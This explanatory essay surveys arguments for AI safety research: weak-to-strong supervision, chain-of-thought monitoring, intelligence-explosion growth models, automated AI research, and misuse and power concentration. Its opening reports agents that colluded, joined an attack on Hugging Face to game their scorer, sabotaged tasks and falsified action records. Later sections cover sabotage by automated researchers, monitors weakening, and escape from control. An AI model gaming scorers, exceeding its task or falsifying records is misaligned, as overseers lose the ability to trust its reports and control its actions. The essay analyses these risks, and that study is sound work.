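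OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, and they tried to pass them anyway. They formed teams, shared tools and assigned work. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked, sometimes after a "recruiter" pressured them.

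Around 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping for clues about the automatic scorer. During the busiest period, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board quickly took part. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help their peers.

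The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. A shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the records and disqualify them. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal model that the investigators call "highly persistent". Customers want persistence in a software agent, which makes it awkward to train away.

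The incident is strong evidence that a system can pursue a score in ways its developers never intended, and keep going after recognising that it shouldn't. The evidence on resistance to correction is more mixed. The agents worked hard to corrupt the process that evaluated them, but the investigators did not describe a sustained effort to stop people from shutting them down.

The agents escaped supervision through their numbers, their speed and a gap in their isolation. Investigators could read and follow the agents' reasoning, so the case is not evidence that supervision failed because people couldn't understand the work. Numbers, speed and gaps in isolation can all cause trouble well before superintelligence, which makes the safety problem more urgent but also means that the six-step argument describes only part of it.

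Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this a security failure with an ordinary remedy. The investigation can't settle whether that is right, because its agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The incident does undermine the expectation that people will give AI access gradually, as they come to trust it, because the agents took access that nobody had decided to give them.

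Amodei concedes that the damage was small, but argues that an equally misaligned and more capable group could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He offers this as a worry about a trend, not a calculation. He also says that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic, and does not treat this one as a rival's embarrassment.

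### A plan to automate the research

Three years earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI had announced a research programme based on the supervision argument. Its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. A solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers. OpenAI chose superintelligence rather than AGI as the target because it was harder and nobody knew how quickly the technology would develop.

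The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a vast amount of computing power to help align stronger systems. To align that first researcher, the team would need a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, using AI systems to help judge other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would then search the model automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

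AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview about the plan, describes the goal as a trustworthy human-level researcher that could help solve the rest of the problem. Trustworthiness is important because if the automated researcher subtly sabotaged its work, people would again have to judge research that might be too hard for them. Starting at about human level makes sabotage easier to detect, because human experts can still follow the early results. Detection gets harder with each generation of AI that helps to align the next.

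Mowshowitz (2026) raises another difficulty in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*. A machine that can automate alignment research looks very similar to one that can automate AI research in general, so a company building the first will probably get the second as well. OpenAI has kept the plan, and Pachocki still wants an automated researcher to work on alignment. However, Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely.

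OpenAI promised the programme 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", so the promised amount would not grow as the company acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and 1,000 by the end of the four years, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the later total. OpenAI closed the team in 2024, and half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received the promised share.

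### Weak supervisors and strong students

Nobody had a superhuman model to supervise, so in the programme's best-known experiment Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of the human and a strong model in place of the superintelligence. The computing power used to pretrain their models varied by a factor of about ten million.

They first trained the weak model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained the strong model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect supervisor. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

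PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's best score − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the strong model trained on correct answers 84%, the PGR is 12/24, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0%, and one that matches the strong model trained on correct answers gets 100%.

| Task | PGR from training on the weak labels | PGR with the improvements |
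|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 25% with the weakest supervisor and largest student; often above 50% for large students | Nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the two models were close | Higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | About 30–40%, with help from the correct answers |

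The strong student models nearly always outperform their weaker teachers, which counts against the claim that faulty supervision must produce a faulty system. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already understands much of the task from pretraining, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. Similarly, a skilled music student can tell from a teacher's clumsy performance which piece to play, without copying the wrong notes.

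The improvement in language tasks came from an extra term in training that rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For chess, the researchers used a chain of models, each training a slightly larger one. Neither method worked on every task, and the results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to the one developers use to align chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

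The experiments were also easier than supervising a real superintelligence would be. The students had read plenty of human-level work in pretraining, whereas superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text and could be harder to draw out. The students also had little practice at imitating weak models, but a future system will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. It might learn to give the answer its supervisor expects, even when that answer is wrong. Burns and colleagues saw a mild form of this when students with much weaker supervisors improved early in training and then got worse as they picked up their supervisors' mistakes.

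More practically, the formula needs the correct answers. Researchers had them for chess puzzles, but nobody would have them for a question that only a superintelligence could solve, so nobody could calculate how much of the gap the student had recovered. Also, none of the students in the experiment was trying to mislead anyone, and the experiment left out the final stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model searches for outputs that score well and may find the flaws in its judge.

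Later theory has clarified when the method should work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student predicting numerical quantities has an error lower than its teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies its teacher perfectly does no better than the teacher. For tasks that sort things into categories, the paper identifies the weak teacher as a main limit, because it has to do well on new examples and its confidence has to match how often it is right. The paper also warns against training the student for too long, which fits what Burns and colleagues saw.

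Those conditions are hard to meet when the weak supervisor is a person. People are often confidently wrong about things they barely understand, and in the theory, such teachers are a problem.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's values will carry over to new situations, so Pachocki argues that ways of checking alignment may now matter even more than ways of producing it. OpenAI's main bet has been to monitor the model's chain of thought, which is its written reasoning. Developers reward the model for its results and don't reward or penalize this reasoning, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look respectable.

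*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) explains why reading models' written reasoning has worked. The design of current models forces them to write out intermediate steps on difficult tasks, and they struggle to keep information out of those steps even when told to. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agents tampered with records of their actions but did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning, so investigators could read why they had joined the attack.

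Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this method, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone. Models are also getting better at managing their own reasoning, and at solving problems without writing any of it down. Korbak had warned of similar dangers, including a drift away from readable English and a shift towards reasoning in numbers that people cannot read.

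This is some of the best evidence for the supervision argument, because admitting that the main tool for watching a company's models is getting weaker does little to help sell them. But Pachocki gives no figures for the decline in his essay, and he thinks it may be reversible. He hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal activity. If that works, it would weaken the claim that people can't supervise what they can't understand, because a monitor might catch a lie about a proof without anyone following the proof.

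### Would more research be enough?

Even people who accept every earlier step disagree about what should follow. Amodei thinks research of this kind can work if researchers have enough time. He argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

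This leaves less time than the last step of the argument suggests. Researchers need the methods before superintelligence exists, but they can develop them only on systems that already show some of its dangers, so they may have only a short period in which to do the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers' safety research will not be enough. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with anything like present methods should be expected to end in human extinction. They want governments to stop anyone from building one. On this view, giving a research team a fifth of a company's computers creates false confidence, because success with weaker models cannot show that a method will still work on a system that might be strong enough to defeat it.

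In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motivations would not necessarily cause disaster, because it could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. In his view, people would need enough control over its motives and options to use its work, including its work on making the next generation of AI safe, but they wouldn't need to give it a complete and perfect set of human values.

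Carlsmith's standard is much easier to meet than perfection, and it fits how people treat one another. An employer can rely on an accountant's work without sharing the accountant's deepest values. But the situations that matter most include a real chance to escape human control, and nobody can safely test a powerful system by giving it one. Developers can stage a false chance, but the system may recognise it as false. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to say that evidence from weaker systems might not carry over to stronger ones. Their confidence that it won't carry over needs more support, because strong student models have already generalised better than their supervisors' mistakes would suggest.

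### Aligned but beyond control

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders made a separate claim that would apply even if all this research succeeded. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

If control means being able to stop a system, people can control a system they don't understand. A person who can't understand a chess engine's moves can still close the program. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed an order to stop would also be under control in this sense, even if no one could understand its plans.

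Control can also mean deciding what happens, which seems closer to what OpenAI has in mind. Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* reports that Altman warned against handing decision-making power to advanced systems. Suppose an aligned AI runs a country's electricity grid and recommends a two-day blackout to prevent a much worse failure in ten years. No engineer can follow its reasoning, so the government can refuse but can't tell whether refusing would be wise. After the AI has been right a few hundred times, officials approve its recommendations out of habit, and the AI is in effect making the decisions.

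People can rely on experts they don't understand without losing control to them. A patient, for example, can ask another surgeon or look up how earlier patients fared. If a machine is more capable than every human expert, the second opinion has to come from another machine. That might work if the two were built independently, but it would be little help if they shared the same flaws.

The kind of alignment also matters. A goal-aligned system might carry out an order that its owner would regret. A value-aligned one might refuse to stop if it believed that stopping would hurt people. If it were right, refusing would be good for them, but they would still not be in control. A *perfectly* aligned system would presumably also respect people's wish to stay in charge. It could explain itself, move slowly and choose plans that people can follow, even if it performed somewhat worse as a result. If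 perfect alignment includes all that, OpenAI's claim comes close to contradicting itself.

The claim is stronger as a point about evidence, because people would need some understanding of a system to find out whether it was perfectly aligned, and one that only seemed aligned might look exactly the same. That is a good reason to treat alignment and control as separate requirements, as OpenAI does when it says that powerful systems must be "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the first limit on superintelligence to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Such monitoring was already getting harder in September, by Pachocki's account.

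## The argument from AI that improves AI

Researchers will need time to learn how to supervise a superintelligence, if they can at all. Another argument for early safety work is that they may have very little time, because AI could go from human level to superintelligence quickly.

In 1965, Good argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition has to hold for the first machine, because people would no longer be designing the ones after it.

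Good's premises do not establish how fast the improvements would come or how large they would remain. If the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later gain is half the previous one, no machine in the series will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires gains that stay the same size or arrive faster and faster.

### Slowing, steady and runaway growth

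A simple equation separates these cases:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

Here x is the level of AI capability, dx/dt is how fast it is rising, and a sets the starting speed. The exponent e describes the feedback. When e is zero, capability grows by a constant percentage, which is exponential growth. When e is above zero, the percentage rises as AI improves. When e is below zero, the percentage falls because, although AI still helps improve AI, the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

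Suppose x starts at 1 and a is 0.693 a year, so that capability doubles every year when e is zero.

| Capability reaches | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1 year | 0.8 years |
| 4 | 2.9 years | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 16 | 8.7 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 | 88 years | 10 years | 2.8 years |

With e at 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 2.9 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the point where x would become infinite a singularity. Genewein and colleagues trace the idea's use for self-improving AI to Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Nothing physical becomes infinite, and they point out that friction usually slows such growth into an S-shaped curve long before that point. Nobody knows when this slowdown would happen in AI research.

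The three curves are very hard to tell apart at the start. After six months, capability stands at 1.38, 1.41 and 1.46, and most benchmarks would be too noisy to detect the difference. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes, without using the equation, that people may be unable to detect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance.

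### Where the growth comes from

Genewein and colleagues measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Over the past decade, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Spending on chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's level, which has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Multiplying the three factors gives an annual growth factor of 11.25 for effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10.

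Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for every copy of an AI system that developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people on Earth. The spending trend looks the least likely to last. If spending kept multiplying by 2.5 each year, $100 billion would become about $950 trillion after a decade, several times the annual output of the world economy. The paper estimates that even without growth in spending, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall to a quarter of its previous level each year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

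Ability may not rise in proportion to effective compute. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, tenfold growth in compute every year produces only steady progress.

The paper describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could all happen together. Developers could scale up present methods with more computing power. They could find a new paradigm, as they did when the transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced earlier designs. Superintelligence could also emerge from a large collective of AI agents, much like Bostrom's collective superintelligence. The last pathway is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces more capable AI.

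Different frictions would slow different pathways. A shortage of good training data would hurt scaling most, although models might get around it by learning from practice in simulations and in the real world. Stronger models might need so much computing power that developers could run only a few copies, which would limit collectives. Present methods might reach their limits by the end of the decade, and further progress would then depend on a new paradigm. Recursive self-improvement could stall on research tasks that still need people. Genewein and colleagues treat the size of each friction as an open question.

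### What developers measured in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways for the public to track how much of the company's research is done by AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February.

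IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how much of each kind of work AI did. A separate Claude evaluator then rated the work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI. The method's obvious weakness is that Claude assessed its own work, so any tendency to overrate its part could affect both the investigation and the rating.

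Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality.

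In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, OpenAI adds up the hours that all agents run, including those launched by other agents, and divides by eight. Ten agents that spend four hours on a dead end therefore add five agent-workdays to the total. The figure measures running time, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes it as more than three days of research output for each human day.

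Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at real tasks from researchers, excluding tasks with uncertain outcomes. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI updated in November. In October, agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without help, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate doubled from 23% to 46%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

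The help is also expensive. In August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

### Why more code is not the same as faster research

Besides writing code, a researcher has to choose a question, wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean. Suppose writing code takes half of the working week and AI makes it eight times faster. The week's work would then take 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 of a week, so research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the speed would only double. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

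Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to the eightfold rise. If other work were a strict bottleneck, people who spent half the week on it could at most double their useful code, however quickly AI wrote it. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that the bottleneck is not strict or that much of the extra code is for jobs nobody would previously have bothered to do. Anthropic says some of the code is for such jobs, as engineers now build exploratory tools and fix problems they had put off for years.

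A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic, where it had access to internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

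The estimated speed-up is very uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

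If the central estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, a factor of about 127. Chips and spending would still supply a factor of 3.75, so algorithms would have to supply a factor of about 34 in a year. At their old rate of a factor of 3 a year, that would have taken 3.2 years. Cotra's estimate is a little lower, at 2 to 3 times the old pace after allowing for uncertainty.

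Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, research speed rises with the square root of labour. Making research 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. But staff estimates are weak support, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey in a risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of judging such effects accurately.

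### What acceleration does to safety work

If AI doubles the pace of capability research and safety research doesn't speed up, the gap between what models can do and what safeguards can handle widens every year. Safety researchers would have to speed up by the same factor to keep the gap from widening. Amodei gives this as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and proposes a limit on self-improvement. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety progress will keep pace.

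Some safety work takes a set amount of time, however fast AI development becomes. A developer might release a model every 12 months and need six months to study how each one behaves in use. If AI shortened the interval between releases to four months, the next model would be out before the developer had finished studying the last one. Copies of an AI system could analyse the data faster, but collecting it would still take six months. AI would not speed up legislatures much either.

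Human attention is limited too. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. AI does the rest of the sorting. If agents did ten times as much work and the number of reviewers stayed the same, people would review about one in 20,000 flagged records instead of one in 2,000.

A company may also learn too late that it has entered the period of fast progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but its assessment came almost four months later, which is late for an early warning.

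### Can AI do the alignment research?

The most hopeful answer is that the same acceleration will help safety research, as OpenAI's Superalignment plan assumed. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that supports this hope. The company gave a group of Claude agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, and scored them on how much of the performance gap they recovered. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed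 every experiment and shared their findings.

The agents' methods scored so well that a person who saw only the score would have thought the problem almost solved, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. This failure is important because developers need methods that work on the systems they release.

Critics object that the plan is circular, because developers would need alignment research to build an AI they could trust to do alignment research. A misaligned AI could leave a flaw in its successor, by accident or on purpose, and the successor would then help to build the next model. Anthropic acknowledges that rare misalignment could compound in this way until people lose control. For example, if each generation has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody notices, the chance that at least one does so within ten generations is about 18%. With faster research,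 developers would get through those ten generations sooner.

A circular method can still work. Machinists can make a very flat metal plate without a flat one to copy, by grinding three rough plates against one another in turn. Two plates can fit together perfectly while one bulges and the other is hollow, but the third exposes the error. Developers could likewise have different AI systems check one another's research. This depends on the systems having different errors. Three copies of the same model, or three models that learned from much the same data, might all overlook the same flaw.

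The charge of circularity is therefore strongest where nobody can check the results independently. People can accept a proof that passes a proof checker, or an algorithm that makes training measurably cheaper, without trusting the motives of the AI that produced it, but they would have to trust its judgement that a new training method will keep a much stronger system honest in situations nobody has tested. This favours capability research, because more of its results can be clearly scored. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety as an open question, and proposes measurements to find out. METR's evidence of a doubling came mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it gives little reason to expect an equal speed-up in the parts of alignment research that matter most.

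### How strong are the doubts about an explosion?

The most concrete objection is the shortage of computing power. A company with a thousand good ideas gains little from them if it has only enough chips to test ten. If labour and experiments are partly interchangeable, as Cotra assumes, 100 times as much labour makes research ten times as fast, but if experiments are a strict bottleneck, the extra labour makes no difference. OpenAI says that computing power already limits its progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Better algorithms partly answer the objection by reducing the computing power some experiments need, and good researchers also waste fewer experiments. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against a strict limit in the near term. That finding is much weaker evidence about the several years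 of growth that a full explosion might need.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the case for an explosion depends on growth accelerating for a long time, and that its supporters have not given enough evidence that it would. Ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures, and one slow step can hold up an entire process. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption.

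Thorstad's criticism is convincing against anyone who expects unlimited growth, but the safety argument requires much less growth than that. In the worked example, capability with e at 0.5 reaches 1,000 times its starting level in 2.8 years. If friction stopped it there, the curve would be S-shaped, as Thorstad would expect, but safety researchers would still have had less than three years. The 2026 evidence doesn't establish that e is above zero. One doubling of pace, with a lower estimate of 1.1 times, could be the start of a runaway curve or a single step to a faster, steady rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the disputed point, that the feedback will continue.

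In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He thinks the companies avoid the technical problem by claiming that their models will solve it for them. He calls this claim a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have promoted since Good's paper.

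Newport is right that an account of AI improving itself can leave out a necessary step. If superintelligence needs a fundamentally new idea, agents that are excellent at running experiments might never find it. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether present methods can produce the judgement to choose the right problems. In a related test, its models were useful for catching mistakes but still well behind good human judgement. For 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, an AI judge that knew how each session ended preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model five months earlier. For 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

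Anthropic replies that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI already does much of that work. AI's recent results in mathematics also make it harder to believe that language models are many breakthroughs away from exceeding the best human specialists, at least in that field. Genewein and colleagues cite one such result from 2026, a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Newport's "cannot" is more confident than the evidence allows. His doubt about research judgement is better supported, and is a reason to expect people to remain part of the process for longer.

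Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has argued for much longer timelines than the companies give, partly because progress needs computing power and experiments as well as clever researchers. A doubling of research speed at one company is only weak evidence against that view, since automating most human work requires much more than automating AI research. If Erdil is right, safety researchers would have time for several programmes as long as the four-year Superalignment plan. But developers who delayed safety work because they expected a long wait could not recover the time if they were wrong.

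## Misuse, concentrated power and the question of who builds it first

The arguments about supervision and self-improvement concern AI that does things its developers never intended. Developers also have reasons for safety work that would hold even if every system obeyed. An obedient AI would help someone who wanted to spread a disease or a small group that wanted to rule everyone else. Both dangers depend on who has the technology, so developers argue that they should be the ones to build it.

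### Renting an expert

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei points out that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Anyone skilled enough to make a biological weapon has probably trained for years and has a career to lose, while the people who most want to kill strangers tend to lack the discipline. One exception was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried to make biological weapons but failed, even though one member had trained in virology. AI with expert skill would give the ability to people who have only the motive.

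In a hypothetical country of 300 million people, one person in a million wants to cause mass death and one in 10,000 has the skill to do it. If motive and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.03. If everyone can get the skill from an AI system, the number is 300. Safeguards and the difficulty of the work might stop 99% of them, but three would remain.

Sceptics replied that the information was already on the internet. Amodei answers that written sources leave out much of the practical know-how. He worries more about a model that coaches a beginner through the whole process over weeks or months, the way technical support helps someone fix a computer. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas, and models have improved a great deal since.

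The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people newly able to carry out a biological attack may not want to. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and takes months of patience. In the example, these drawbacks would reduce the number of would-be attackers from 300, perhaps drastically. But a single successful attack could kill millions, so the number would have to fall almost to zero, and Amodei thinks it is reckless to rely on unstable people not changing their habits.

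Attackers already use AI to break into computers, but Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biology. This is partly because cyberattacks are less likely to kill anyone and partly because defenders can use the same tools. A model that finds a software flaw for a thief can also find it for the software's owner, who can fix it. Cotra compares this to police who need cars to catch criminals in cars (*Could a company overpower nations?*, 2026). Defence against a disease is much slower, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to detect it, develop a vaccine and deliver the vaccine to a whole population.

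A system with the skill of a good specialist is enough for this kind of misuse if it is cheap and available to everyone, so the misuse argument supports safeguards on models well short of superintelligence. A far more capable system would add to the danger because it might help someone create organisms that no scientist can make today.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. People keep finding ways around that training, so Anthropic and some of its rivals also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. Amodei reports that on some models these add close to 5% to the cost of producing answers. Companies that make DNA to order could provide another safeguard by screening orders, but in one MIT study 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that screening should have stopped.

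### Power that needs few people

A model that follows its developer's rules when they conflict with its user's wishes protects the public from malicious users, but not from a malicious developer or a government that gives the developer orders.

Amodei argues that dictators' need for other people's help has limited how repressive governments can be, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can leak a plan. Fully autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove that limit. He fears a world with too few "fingers on the button", where a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. China's Communist Party worries him most, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. Amodei heads an AI company himself and admits that this makes the last warning awkward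 to write.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise warns that AI-controlled militaries could make coups more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose a plot fails if any participant refuses or talks, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. A plot that needs ten people succeeds about 90% of the time, while one that needs 1,000 succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Real plotters influence one another, and coups with thousands of soldiers do succeed, so the true difference is smaller. But replacing those 1,000 people with machines that never refuse would still remove much of the risk to the plotters.

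The group with that opportunity might be a company. Cotra notes that the leading developers have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, and argues that a lead of that size could become decisive if AI speeds up its own development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that when growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone is on the same path. Under the growth equation from the intelligence-explosion argument, with the feedback exponent at 0.5, a company three months ahead of another starts with AI that is about 20% more capable. Two and a half years later, its AI is about eight times as capable as the other company's, although the gap is still three months. With steady exponential growth, the lead would have stayed at about 19%.

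At that point nobody else's AI might be good enough to defend against the leader's. The police and the army could end up relying on one company's system to protect them from that same system. If the company had trained it to be loyal to the chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be full of double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best model and use it to design weapons.

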